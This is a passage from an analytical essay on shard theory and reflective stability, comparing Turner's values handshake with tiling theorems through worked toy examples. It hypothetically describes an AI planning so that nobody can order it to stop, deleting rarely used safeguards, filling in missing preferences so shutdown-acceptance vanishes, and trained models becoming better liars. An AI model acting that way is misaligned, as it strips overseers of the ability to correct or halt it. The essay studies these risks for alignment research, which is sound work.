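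Shards can compete for resources without directly opposing each other. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples both need materials and energy, but neither aims to prevent what the other favours. Turner expects such shards to divide resources and gain from the trade. One might use the comets best suited to diamonds while the other uses those best suited to staples.

Pope draws a similar line between traits people want to keep and traits they don't mind changing. Someone who wants to stay a good person may happily take a pill that makes them better at JavaScript than at Python, even though they are now better at Python. Pope thinks people come to endorse some traits partly because of other people's feedback and partly by applying their preferences to their own preferences.

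Turner presents the conditions tentatively and says the subject needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of value coalitions. The diamond story also leaves open how to ensure that the diamond-shard is connected to the AI's model of itself, so that other shards do not remove it.

### The values handshake

Once the AI has secured itself against outside threats and drift, it still has several shards that can work against each other. Turner lists them along with the situations in which they are mainly active:

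| Shard | Mainly active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | In most situations |
| Being near diamonds | When the AI can easily bring diamonds close |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby |
| Seeking power | In most situations, especially when the AI can gain options or improve its chance of survival |
| Reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
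| Games | When a video game is nearby or in progress |
| Human approval (weak) | Near people, in settings like those of early training |

Suppose the AI is near some diamonds and has a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The nearby diamonds activate the seeing-diamonds shard, which prevails for the moment. The AI stops to look at them, and the chance passes. If it had collected the distant diamonds first, it could have come back to look at the nearby ones. It would then have had 100 more diamonds and more to look at.

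A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Turner argues that the AI's strongest and most reflective shards would all favour a self-modification that stops this kind of waste. The shards settle on one consistent policy, a bargain called the values handshake. The AI then acts on a single utility function in every situation, with terms for diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds, power, games won and the other things its main shards favoured.

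The argument that the shards would remove obvious waste is strong if they can foresee that waste. It works best when their aims are compatible, as they are here, because looking at the diamonds can wait. It doesn't show how the AI should choose when more of one thing means less of another. Turner's best guess is that each shard that gets some endorsement on reflection has a weight roughly proportional to its strength. Turner's own avoidance of spiders, for instance, might hardly count.

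Turner also assumes that the bargain ends in one utility function. But the AI could avoid this loss with a simpler rule, such as collecting time-limited diamonds first, and otherwise let its shards act as before. The wiki entry *Shard Theory* describes shards in large networks as sophisticated enough to be modeled as negotiating with each other. Turner doubts that they are best modeled as fully rational agents, which makes it harder to predict what bargain they would reach.

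The handshake connects shard theory to tiling-agent theory. Turner describes its result as a reflectively stable utility function that is active everywhere, and the goal-preservation argument applies to agents with such a function. If the assumptions of that argument hold, the AI will produce only successors that serve this function.

The earlier arrangement of separate, contextual shards is not reflectively stable, because an AI that has it chooses to replace it. After the change, the diamond AI still values diamonds, power and games, but it no longer stops to look at a diamond just because one is nearby. The satisficer that builds a maximiser similarly keeps its task but changes how it makes decisions.

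## Which contextual values would survive reflection

The diamond story works only if the diamond-shard keeps its influence while the AI examines and merges its values. In 2022, soon after Turner published the story, Nate Soares argued that nothing in it shows this will happen.

Soares expected the AI's values to go wrong even before it begins to reflect. He argued that an AI trained only to find diamonds will never learn to think well, but that if engineers give it tasks that require thought, reward will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected its interest in diamonds to split into a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain way and for being near diamonds. Turner agreed that the AI would pick up goals like these, but expected them to exist alongside the diamond-shard instead of replacing it. One of his main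 worries was that the diamond-shard would form badly, though he thought fairly simple changes to training might prevent this.

### Small differences in how conflicts are settled

Soares's main point was that the result of reflection depends heavily on how an agent resolves its inner conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or might decide that their concern for nearby people was excessive. Either decision removes the inconsistency, and the original value, which was active only when the victims were close, does not determine which one to choose.

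Soares also gives the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but it may not survive reflection.

Turner accepted that a value's strength alone does not decide whether it survives reflection. He thought strength was some evidence, because people usually endorse the things they often enjoy. But by his conditions for a shard to last, the enjoyment must also be active when the person reflects, and other powerful values must not directly oppose it. Here kindness and empathy do oppose the enjoyment of mocking the group. If the person stops, the reason is therefore understandable, and Turner denied that reflection can remove just any value for reasons nobody can follow.

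Turner's conditions can explain a person's decision after they reflect, but predicting it also requires knowing when and where they will reflect. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that during an argument enjoyment adds 8 points to mocking the group and unease subtracts 1. When the person is alone the next morning, enjoyment adds 1 and unease subtracts 3, so if they decide then what kind of person to be, they will give up mocking. If they decide over dinner with friends who share the dislike, enjoyment might still add 5 and unease subtract 1, and they would carry on.

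### What the diamond-shard can veto

Soares predicted that the merged goal would lead the AI to fill the universe with something other than diamonds. Turner asked why the diamond-shard would not bid against such a plan. If an AI makes most of its decisions by asking which option leads to more diamonds, it will foresee that adopting a certain utility function would lead to none, and refuse to adopt it. Turner called this argument "pretty strong" while agreeing that reflection is sensitive in some ways.

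The veto rules out the worst mergers, but it does not pick one. Suppose an AI has a diamond-shard and a staple-shard that get in each other's way, so that it makes only 10 tonnes of each. It could adopt any of three utility functions:

| Utility function | Diamonds (tonnes) | Staples (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours diamonds | 40 | 12 |
| Balanced | 25 | 25 |
| Favours staples | 12 | 40 |

Each of these options is better for both shards than the present arrangement, so neither shard has reason to veto any of them. The choice depends on how the shards bargain, and perhaps on which option the AI thinks of first. The AI will have reason to protect whichever option it adopts, because the utility function is one of Yudkowsky's reflectively consistent degrees of freedom, so a small difference in the bargaining could have a permanent effect.

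Turner and Soares were also judging the story by different standards. Soares had in mind the problem, set by researchers at MIRI, of building an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing. Turner thought this problem was badly chosen, and *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* does not aim at such an AI. None of the three functions in the table would satisfy Soares, but all of them would satisfy Turner if 12 tonnes counts as a lot of diamonds.

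How well the veto protects diamonds also depends on how accurate the shard's concept of a diamond is. A shard that had formed around glittering stones would reject any merger without glittering stones but accept one that replaced diamonds with glittering glass.

Commenters looked for evidence in human history. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but gave them many separate drives, such as wanting sex and wanting their children to be safe. A commenter, lc, asked whether these drives stop people from having children as they become more capable. Another commenter answered that to some extent they do. People with more education and income have fewer children, and contraception and pets let people satisfy some of these drives without having children. If each generation fails to replace itself, the number of descendants eventually falls to zero. lc replied that in every country some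 people still want many children, despite having contraception and other opportunities.

This supports Soares's claim that correlates of a goal can diverge from the goal, but it also shows that the divergence can be partial. It is weaker evidence about reflection, since most of the change came from new options and not from people reconsidering their values.

### Values tied to planning

One commenter on Soares's critique expected the final utility function to reflect only one or a few shards, those most closely tied to the AI's reflective thinking. The commenter thought shards for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage because they are closely tied to the planning machinery that first examines the AI itself. Many safety properties would be weaker additions, which the reflecting part of the AI would treat as arbitrary code to plan around.

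The commenter compared these properties to an urge for ice cream. Someone may want ice cream whenever they see it without believing that eating it is valuable in itself. If they think carefully about their life, they treat the urge as a fact to take into account. They might buy ice cream because they will enjoy it, or avoid the shop because they are on a diet.

Under Turner's conditions, the urge is also a weak candidate for the final utility function, because it is inactive when there is no ice cream around, which is when the person mostly reflects. But few strong values oppose it, so it may well persist as an urge.

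This kind of persistence would not be enough for a safeguard. Suppose an AI has learned to stop whenever a person tells it to, through a shard that is active only when someone gives the order. While planning, the AI might foresee that an order to stop would interrupt its work and arrange for nobody to be able to give one. It would still obey every order it heard. Similarly, in the outgroup example, an ambitious politician who finds mockery useful might deal with the unease by no longer reading what the targets write.

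Among the shards Turner lists, power-seeking has an early advantage because it is active in most situations. The diamond-shard has the same advantage because every training task ended with a diamond. The objection therefore applies less to the diamond-shard than to values that matter only occasionally, as many safeguards do.

### Training the AI to reflect

Another commenter replied to Soares that reflection is a context like any other. Engineers could put the AI in situations that make it reflect and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. It would also reflect a little during ordinary training. On this view, researchers could study how strongly training on mazes makes the diamond-shard activate when the AI thinks about itself.

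This reply gives shard theory a method for turning a strong contextual value into a reflective one. Parents and friends do something similar in the outgroup example when they praise a child for reconsidering a cruel joke.

Engineers can reward only what the AI says or does, and an AI that understands its training can give the answer they want. Another commenter proposed training a million AIs with different reward functions, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, then repeating the experiment using what they learned. The commenter worried that the AIs that seemed best might only be better liars, and thought the plan would need reliable tools for reading a network's internal workings.

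The other difficulty is that an AI can reflect in many ways. A long chain of reasoning may lead it to an argument unlike anything in its training, so a shard that is active in short training exercises may be inactive by the time the AI reaches a conclusion. Training would have to cover arguments the AI might invent later, which its designers may not anticipate.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) offers limited experimental evidence. Each language model had nine runs of repeatedly revising itself, for a total of 54 runs. The same three values appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. No model developed a value that favoured deception, manipulation, power-seeking or harm, which counts a little against the prediction that power-seeking will dominate. However, these are only the values the models stated. GPT-4o kept stating the shared values through more than 100 iterations,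 although a blind judge could not tell its changes apart. The models may also have repeated the kinds of values their original training had taught them to express.

Soares and Yudkowsky have since restated their doubts in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they argue that an AI judges its flaws by its present standards, and that its preferences about its own preferences are no more likely to be kind than its preferences about the world. A companion page, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, notes that people revise their values by introspection and by resolving inner tensions, but argues that AIs will not by default do this in the way people would want.

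If an AI likes helping people but has no view about whether it ought to, the argument gives no reason to expect that it will form one by reflecting. But the argument does not rule out Turner's case, in which a strong value already guides the AI's decisions when it reflects.

### Whether the result is an expected utility maximiser

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser. Turner agreed that a wide range of such minds would, but considered this a mild claim. In his view, an agent makes a utility function for its own use in evaluating decisions.

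In his example, an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, but its dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with less of both. As in the handshake, both shards would favour a way of deciding that avoids this. If they could foresee the result, they would not favour a utility function that led the agent to fill the universe with tiny shapes that technically count as dogs and diamonds. The agent would also focus on becoming consistent in the situations it expects to meet, because working out what to do in very strange ones takes a lot of computation.

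Dai asked why the agent would stop there. An explicit utility function representing both values would guarantee that the shards never interfered with each other, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with other agents.

He also listed ways in which the process could go badly:

- The shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards need not be very intelligent.
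- The function might suit the AI and not people, because the AI's shards differ from human ones in content or relative strength.
- Competition might push AIs to become more like maximisers before they are ready, or to build riskier AIs that compete better.

In a related exchange, Dai asked how an AI with a distorted version of a human value would correct it before becoming reflectively stable. The question is hard for shard theory because the argument that a good shard would survive reflection applies equally to a distorted one. Turner called Dai's points great and did not claim to have answered them. He thought that the more interests take part in the bargaining, the more likely it is that some of them match what people want.

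That gives people some hope of a share, but the share may be small, and a distorted shard could use the rest in ways that harm them. The table above counts only diamonds and staples, so it leaves out such harm. If mass-producing staples poisoned the water supply, a diamond-shard's success would not make people any safer.

Another participant suggested leaving reflective stability to an AI that is smarter than people and already aligned with them. This postpones the problem, since that AI must have kept its good values while becoming smarter. Dai complained that shard theory's supporters had set aside the reason researchers originally studied utility functions, though he did not want to give an AI a fixed utility function either, at least in present circumstances.

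A more recent forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, is about models that write out their reasoning. One contributor thought that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since they are not maximisers and do not treat reward as their goal, but expected both of these to change by default as models become more intelligent and reflect more. The person who started the discussion was unsure whether this counts against the theory, because a well-known summary of it includes the claim that "agentic shards will seize power". If the theory describes only the stage before agentic shards seize power, it cannot be used to predict which values will remain afterwards.

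### Replacing many values with a simpler one

Richard Ngo objects that shard theory skips the most interesting question, which is how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. The theory's original account compares most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo wants to know how such simple units combine into larger ones that pursue goals, and how those combine in turn. Turner replied that he had not ignored the question, but had got stuck and burned out before he could publish more than the basics.

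Ngo gives his own answer in the 2023 essay *Value systematization*. He uses the term for a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Pressure towards simplicity favours a few broad values, while pressure towards conservatism favours keeping the values the agent already has.

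Utilitarians, who aim to produce as much welfare as possible, are Ngo's clearest example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and replace most of them with a single value. Someone might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. In shard terms, a bargain can produce a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no power. Ngo therefore does not accept shard theory as an argument that the risk from AI is very low.

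An AI could systematize the same values in different ways. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world, while one that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some ideal setting. Ngo thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect, and they might happen only when the AI meets a new situation, after its developers have tested it.

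The person who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels uneasy about it might combine the unease with their other kind feelings into a concern for everyone, and stop mocking. Or they might combine the enjoyment with loyalty to their friends and pride in their group into the aim that their side should win, and then regard the unease as weakness. Ngo notes that people rarely want to systematize their taste in food, so the urge for ice cream would probably stay as it is. AIs may systematize less than people do, partly because networks have more capacity than brains, so their values don't need to be as simple.

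### Why an agent would accept the simpler value

A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why an agent would ever rewrite itself in this way. Suppose it cares about Alice and Bob. When it plans on a large scale, it may find it convenient to aim at helping humanity, since this usually helps them too. But it has no reason to stop caring about Alice and Bob in particular, and it should check occasionally that the broader aim still serves them. The commenter thought people make the switch because they forget that the broader aim was a shortcut.

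Ngo replied that an agent's earlier values often do not determine what it should do. Many people think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person and away from several, but wrong to push someone in front of it. They also think using a lever is morally the same as using one's hands. These judgements conflict, and people who hold them have no procedure for resolving the conflict. Ngo expects a highly capable mind to notice where its thinking does not make sense and correct it.

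The commenter answered that such people do choose after some hesitation, so one can treat them as adding up several utility functions. Ngo thought this was a wrong description of people who follow moral rules. A third participant suggested that rule-followers could settle each conflict by adding an exception. Their rules would then become more detailed with experience, as a chess expert's do, and they would not need a single principle.

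This disagreement affects what counts as value drift. The commenter's agent has definite values, so replacing them with a broader aim is drift, and the agent should guard against it. Ngo's agent has values that don't cover some questions, and on those questions there is no fact about which option fits its values. Turner's veto assumes an agent more like the commenter's, because a shard can oppose a plan only if it has a definite response to the predicted result.

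### Values that always lose

The commenter also described a way to drop values without changing any action. Suppose a psychopath loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public, but would always lose more money and power by killing than the thrill is worth. The psychopath can then remove the urge and save the effort of considering it. If acting on the urge would sometimes be worth the loss, the psychopath could replace it with a version that is active only in those cases.

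Someone on a permanent strict diet has a reason to remove the urge for ice cream, since the urge never prevails. But the same reasoning applies to good values. If unease about mocking a rival group never prevails, the person can delete that too. An AI might delete a safeguard for emergencies because it expects that the safeguard will always be outweighed.

*Value concretization*, which Ngo describes as an opposing tendency, could also remove a value. An AI that learned to acquire resources, and was then trained only in environments where money was the sole resource, might end up wanting only money. Or it might combine all but one of its values into a single broad one, and drop the last because keeping it separate added too much complexity. The dropped value could be a safeguard that fits no broader principle. Concretization might also help people, since an AI that behaves well in order to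 reach a hidden goal might lose that goal if the goal rarely affects its behavior.

Deleting a value is simplest if it is a separate piece of the mind. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that human values are at present spread through the mind, and that no value is a single chunk of brain matter, concept or plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, without returning to their old habits of spending time together. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate. If an AI's values are spread out like a human's, a shard would be harder to remove and also harder to protect, since changes elsewhere could weaken it.

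### Bargains that keep the shards separate

Turner's handshake ends in one utility function, with weights that depend on the strength of the shards. Ngo has since argued that this is a poor bargain for the parties. A theorem by John Harsanyi shows that, under reasonable-seeming assumptions, a group of expected utility maximisers that merges into one must maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. Ngo's example is two agents who each want as much cake as possible. The average gives all the cake to whichever agent has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake.

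The same thing can happen to shards. Suppose an AI can turn each tonne of material into either one tonne of diamonds or one tonne of staples, and its utility function is

u = 0.6 × diamonds + 0.4 × staples

The merged AI values every tonne at 0.6 as diamonds and 0.4 as staples, so it makes only diamonds. The staple-shard gets nothing, although it had two thirds of the diamond-shard's weight. Turner expected the shards to specialise, which helps the staple-shard if materials differ. If a tonne from one comet yields either two tonnes of staples or one of diamonds, it is worth 0.8 as staples and 0.6 as diamonds, so the AI makes staples from it. The staple-shard would also get a share if each further tonne of diamonds mattered less than the last. Without such conditions, the staple-shard has good reason to reject the merger.

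Ngo suggests that the parties agree on a procedure for making decisions and remain separate. Each could control one type of decision, or they could vote, or one could divide the materials and the other choose a share. Under a good procedure, each party does best by following it, so none gains by lying about what it wants. The parties also don't have to foresee every situation, which they must do when they choose a utility function.

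A commenter objected that such a coalition is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that picking a random leader is a very inefficient bargain. He granted that coalitions can collapse, as countries fall into dictatorship, but added that such countries tend to be overtaken by those that don't. Both arguments are informal, and Ngo has not yet proved which procedures bargaining shards would choose.

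*Coalitional agency* also gives a reason to doubt that the shards closest to planning must win. How a coalition's goals change over time depends heavily on where they started, and even a simple subagent that secures influence early can keep it as others become highly intelligent, much as childhood goals can shape an adult's life. An urge for ice cream could keep control over dessert without the agent ever deciding that ice cream is valuable in itself, and unease about cruelty could keep a veto over what the agent says in public. A safeguard could last in the same way, but it would need its veto before the planning shards were strong enough to block it.

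## The two notions tested on one agent with two contexts

In the diamond story, all the AI's main shards take part when it merges its values. But shards that are active in different places may never be active together, and then it matters which one is active when the agent first becomes able to edit itself. This report's own example below applies both theories to such an agent.

The agent spends part of each day at home and part at work. Its home shard is active only at home, and its work shard only at work. In each place the agent has three options, and each option is worth some number of points to each shard:

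| Place | Option | Points for home shard | Points for work shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Read | 8 | 2 |
| Home | Answer email | 3 | 7 |
| Home | Answer briefly | 7 | 6 |
| Work | Work | 2 | 8 |
| Work | Rest | 7 | 3 |
| Work | Take breaks | 6 | 7 |

Each shard counts points from both places. For instance, the home shard cares whether the agent rests at work, because the agent then has more energy in the evening. A shard that cared only about the place where it is active would have no reason to interfere elsewhere.

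If the agent cannot edit itself, each shard picks its own best option. The agent reads at home and works at work, so the home shard gets 8 + 2 = 10 points and the work shard gets 2 + 8 = 10. Editing makes three other arrangements possible:

| Arrangement | At home | At work | Home shard | Work shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shards | Read | Work | 10 | 10 |
| Merged: the agent maximises the sum of both shards' points | Answer briefly | Take breaks | 13 | 13 |
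| Home shard forces the action at work | Read | Rest | 15 | 5 |
| Work shard forces the action at home | Answer email | Work | 5 | 15 |

The merged agent's pair of actions is the only one of the nine possible pairs that both shards prefer to the present arrangement. The shards therefore have less to bargain over than the diamond-shard and staple-shard did. They also don't need to agree on how a home point compares with a work point, because any weighting that gives the home shard between 20% and 80% leads to the same two actions.

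### Why the unmerged agent does not tile

Suppose the agent is at home and can install a rule that forces it to rest when it is next at work. At home, it judges its options by the home shard's points. Reading and installing the rule is worth 8 + 7 = 15, and reading without the rule is worth 8 + 2 = 10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself.

Theorem 3 states that an agent using UDT 1.0 never has such a preference, but one of its assumptions fails here. The rule forces one action in one other situation, as the theorem requires. With the home shard's points as the utility function, the best pair of actions is reading at home and resting at work, and resting is also the action at work that looks best on its own. The proof therefore works up to the claim that no self-modification beats the best action at home combined with "whichever action looks best at work". That combination is worth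 15.

The last step of the proof drops the condition in quotation marks because the proof assumes the agent is certain that it will take that action anyway. This agent will instead follow the work shard at work, so the value falls from 15 to 10. Demski and colleagues call the missing assumption knowledge of decision procedure, and their formula for it uses the same utility function in every situation.

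In their terms, the agent at home and the agent at work do not trust each other. But if the agent could edit only its behavior in its current location, neither shard could override the other, and the separate shards would last.

They would also last if they were too simple to foresee the conflict. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their own situation. Ngo thinks this is plausible for something like a broad worldview, but less so for lower-level parts of a mind. A home shard that is little more than a habit of picking up a book cannot plan to control what happens at work or negotiate a merger.

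The other three arrangements can all tile. The merged agent counts both shards' points wherever it is, so its best pair of actions is worth 26 and no forced action can improve on that. An agent under the home shard's control counts only home points in both places, and its best pair is worth 15. The same is true of the work shard and work points. Each of these agents satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 3 if it knows its own values and is certain how it will decide.

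None of the three agents has a reason to turn into another. The merged agent would value a takeover by either shard at 20, compared with 26 for staying merged, and the agent that the home shard controls would value a merger at 13, compared with 15 for keeping control. The separate shards do not last once the agent can edit across places, because each shard prefers 15 points to 10. Theorem 3 applies equally to all three agents, so it gives no reason to expect the merged one over the other two.

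### Who is active when editing becomes possible

Turner argues for the values handshake on the grounds that every main shard gains from it, and here each gains 3 points. But if the home shard can edit the agent on its own, it gains 5 points by taking control, so the handshake is its second-best option.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes the handshake as a bargain among the shards active at the time. If this agent first becomes able to edit itself at home, the work shard takes no part in the bargain. Turner calls this an "internal coup". A tripwire of the kind he suggests could undo it, but the tripwire would have to be in place beforehand, because one that the home shard installed after taking over would protect the home shard's control.

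Bidding gives a rough way to calculate how active the work shard must be while the agent is at home. Suppose each shard bids for a plan according to how many points it would gain or lose compared with the present arrangement, and the agent adopts the plan with the highest total:

- If only the home shard is active, its takeover gets 5 points and the handshake gets 3, so the agent adopts the takeover.
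- If both shards are fully active, the takeover gets 5 − 5 = 0 and the handshake gets 3 + 3 = 6, so the agent adopts the handshake.
- If the work shard is active at a quarter of its full strength, both plans get 3.75.

The handshake therefore wins if the work shard has more than a quarter of its full strength while the agent is at home. This supports Turner's condition that a shard must be active when the agent reflects, and suggests that fairly weak activation can be enough. The fraction depends on the made-up numbers, and would be higher if taking control benefited the home shard more or harmed the work shard less.

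Values that are rarely active, such as a safeguard for emergencies, are again at the greatest risk, because they are unlikely to be active when the agent first edits itself.

### What would make the handshake hold

The agent could prevent one-sided edits by following a rule that no edit takes effect until it has approved the edit both at home and at work. The work shard would then reject the home shard's takeover, which would cut the work shard's points from 10 to 5, and the home shard would reject the reverse. Only the merger would pass. This works only if the rule also covers edits to itself. Otherwise the home shard could delete the rule and then take control.

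The shards could also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose an edit lasts for one day, and the shards take turns having the chance to make one. On its own day, the home shard gains 2 points by taking control, because it gets 15 instead of 13. If the work shard responds by taking control the next day, the home shard gets 5 instead of 13 and loses 8. The home shard then does better by keeping to the bargain if it gives tomorrow's points more than a quarter of the weight it gives today's.

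The shards could also settle into a worse pattern. If the work shard will take control on its days whatever happens, the home shard does best to take control on its days too, and each averages 10 points. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 description of a research project on tiling, raises this problem for AIs with different values. It points out that situations that allow cooperation usually also allow almost any other stable pattern, including ones in which nobody gets what they want.

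Repeated dealings also do not help if edits are permanent. The home shard then gets 15 points every day instead of 13, and the work shard can never respond. An AI that can rewrite its own parameters is closer to this case, unless it keeps backups that the other shard can restore.

The remaining possibility is an enforced bargain. Ngo asks what would make agreements between subagents binding when nobody outside enforces them. Later versions of an agent may face great pressure to break costly commitments made by earlier, less intelligent versions, which could not reliably predict whether the later ones would keep them. Ngo tentatively argues from symmetry that agents may settle on keeping their commitments, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to think its future self will keep the ones it makes now.

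The same argument favours the handshake if the shards consider it early enough. Suppose neither knows where the agent will be when it first becomes able to edit itself, and each place is equally likely. If both shards intend to take control when they can, each has an even chance of 15 points or 5, which averages 10. The merger gives each 13 for certain. A shard would prefer the gamble only if it thought it had more than an 80% chance of being the active one.

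But once the agent is at home and able to edit itself, the home shard knows it has won the gamble. To keep the bargain, it would have to act the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which is how UDT decides. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of all the agent's possible selves. In counterfactual mugging, those selves share one utility function, so paying $10 in one case to gain $100 in another is a good deal for all of them. But the shards have different utility functions, so a home shard that used UDT would give up its 2 extra points only if it thought the work shard would do the same given the same opportunity.

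People could enforce the bargain from outside, for example by restoring an earlier copy of the agent whenever one shard takes over. Ngo suggests that the possibility of outside help can change the balance inside an agent. A subagent that shares people's values might gain influence because it could warn them about the others, even if it never does. This requires that it can get a warning out. In the example, the work shard might notice the takeover at work, but by then a rule already controls what the agent does there.

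Once the merger is complete, it needs no enforcement, because the merged agent counts both shards' points in both places. The danger comes before the merger, when one shard can still choose what to write into the agent.

### The guarantees side by side

The example involves Theorem 3 and the values handshake. The table compares them with the other main guarantees.

| Guarantee | What persists | Against which changes | Main assumptions | How certain | How it fails |
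|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with one goal that foresees what its later self will do | Good results by the original utility function | Any edit to its policy or utility function | It always picks the best option and judges the future by its present goal | Theorem | The goal can change where it does not affect results, and small errors in choosing can grow |
| An agent that acts only on proof | Achievement of the goal | Installation of any successor | Its axioms are true, and it has some way around the Löbian obstacle | Theorem that allows no exceptions | A false axiom, or a refusal to approve an equal successor |
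| UDT 1.0 under Theorem 3 | The lack of any strict preference for self-modification | Edits that force one action in one other situation | One utility function throughout, and certainty about how it will decide | Theorem, in a preliminary form | A later self with different values, doubt about later choices, or a tie |
| A strong shard's veto | The shard's influence on decisions | Any change whose effect the agent foresees | The shard is active and strong enough when the agent considers the change | Informal argument | The shard is inactive, or the agent does not foresee the effect |
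| The values handshake | The main shards' aims, but not their separate contexts | Changes that would hinder the merged goal | All the main shards take part, and none can take control alone | Informal argument | One shard takes over, or the merged goal gives a shard almost nothing |

The theorems offer certainty about agents that meet strict conditions. Shard theory's arguments cover a wider range of changes and don't require the agent to have a single goal, but they show only what is likely. The two notions also differ in what has to persist. After the handshake, the example agent still values both reading and finishing its work, but it behaves differently in both places. Someone who wanted the agent to keep reading in the evenings would not count this as persistence.

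The handshake produces a single utility function, but Theorem 3 explains why the agent keeps it only if the agent is certain that it will follow that function everywhere. An agent that has only just merged may doubt this, so the theorem may not apply to it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its old habit will return and it will work without breaks. Its expected total is then 13 + 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 10 = 25.7. If it modifies itself so that it must take breaks, it gets 26, so it prefers to make this edit. The edit does no harm at first, but it could later if a better option appeared at work and the rule kept the agent from taking it.

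The combined argument is also no stronger than the handshake. If the home shard takes control, Theorem 3 can protect the result equally well.

### An agent as a committee

Several researchers have tried to describe a single agent as a group with separate interests, which could give shard theory some of the mathematics it lacks. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with an agent that likes pizza with pepperoni and pizza with mushrooms. It would swap either for a pizza with both toppings, but when offered one for the other, it always prefers to keep the one it has. An indifferent agent would swap them freely.

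No ordinary utility function over pizzas describes this preference, but a committee can. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that committees like this can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. The committee as a whole need not be a utility maximiser, even though each member is one.

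If the two shards formed such a committee, it would accept the merger and reject both takeovers. But a committee whose members all have vetoes protects whatever arrangement it starts with. If the agent began under the home shard's control, with 15 points for the home shard and 5 for the work shard, the home shard would block every change, so the veto protects the work shard only if it is in place before the home shard takes over.

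Every member of Wentworth's committee also takes part in every decision, unlike in an agent whose shards are active only in some contexts. A comment on *Why Subagents?* suggests a looser reading, in which only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision count as members. This fits shard theory better, but the problem returns, because the home shard would then be the only member when the agent is at home.

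### Why a committee might turn into a maximiser

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with the objection that a committee can do better by its members' own standards if it contracts to act as a single maximiser.

The example agent can illustrate this. Suppose the shards have kept their vetoes and agreed to answer email briefly and take breaks, which gives them 13 points each. Two new options then appear at different times:

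- At work, the agent could leave early, which is worth 9 to the home shard and 5 to the work shard. The totals would become 16 and 11, so the work shard objects.
- At home, the agent could take a long work call, which is worth 5 to the home shard and 9 to the work shard. The totals would become 11 and 16, so the home shard objects.

The committee rejects both changes, although together they would give each shard 14 points. If the shards had agreed in advance not to veto any change that raised the sum, both would have gained.

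Wentworth and Lorell make the same argument with two friends choosing a pizza together. Under a contract, each friend gives up one veto, and a lottery decides whether each concession takes effect. The odds keep the pizza they disagree about as likely as before, but shift some probability from one pizza to another that both friends prefer. The post concludes that only a group that already behaves like a utility maximiser has nothing to gain from such a contract.

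Wentworth and Lorell point out that the argument requires the members to hold the same beliefs about which offers will come, or at least to be able to settle the difference with side bets. The members must also be able to make any contract they like and to plan ahead when they sign it. If the home shard in the example expected nearly all the new options to favour the work shard, it would have no reason to give up its veto. Shards that share a world model should disagree less about future offers than separate people do, so the argument is stronger for them.

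The argument matters for safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using missing preferences to build AIs that accept being shut down. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an AI would have a reason to fill in the missing preferences, and the safeguard could disappear.

The argument implies that a committee will become a maximiser of some kind, but not which kind, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as a bargaining problem. A takeover is also consistent with the argument, because an agent controlled by the home shard is a maximiser too. Such an agent also wastes nothing, since no other pair of actions would give the work shard more without giving the home shard less.

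Markets give some evidence of how easily such contracts form. *Why Subagents?* uses markets as its main example of a system that doesn't throw away resources but has no single utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. If contracts could turn a market into a single maximiser, someone could earn money by arranging them, yet most economists say that real markets are not equivalent to a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell see this as a possible business opportunity. But it may mean that such contracts are hard to write or enforce, in which case separate shards might last longer than the argument suggests.

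### A market whose traders have values

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, which comes from the tiling side, proposes giving values to the traders in a logical inductor, whose wealth determines how much they influence the agent's beliefs. The traders would then resemble shards, but mathematicians already have theorems about how such markets behave.

Demski has not worked out the details, but an auction shows roughly how the idea could apply to the example. Suppose the home trader and the work trader can both bid in both places, each bids its own points for every option, and the option with the highest total wins. At home, answering briefly wins with 13 points, while reading and answering email get 10 each. At work, taking breaks wins by the same margin. The traders reach the same result as the handshake without merging.

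If each trader bids in proportion to its wealth, the result stays the same until one trader is more than four times as rich as the other. If the home trader passes that point, the agent reads at home and rests at work, as it would if the home shard had taken over.

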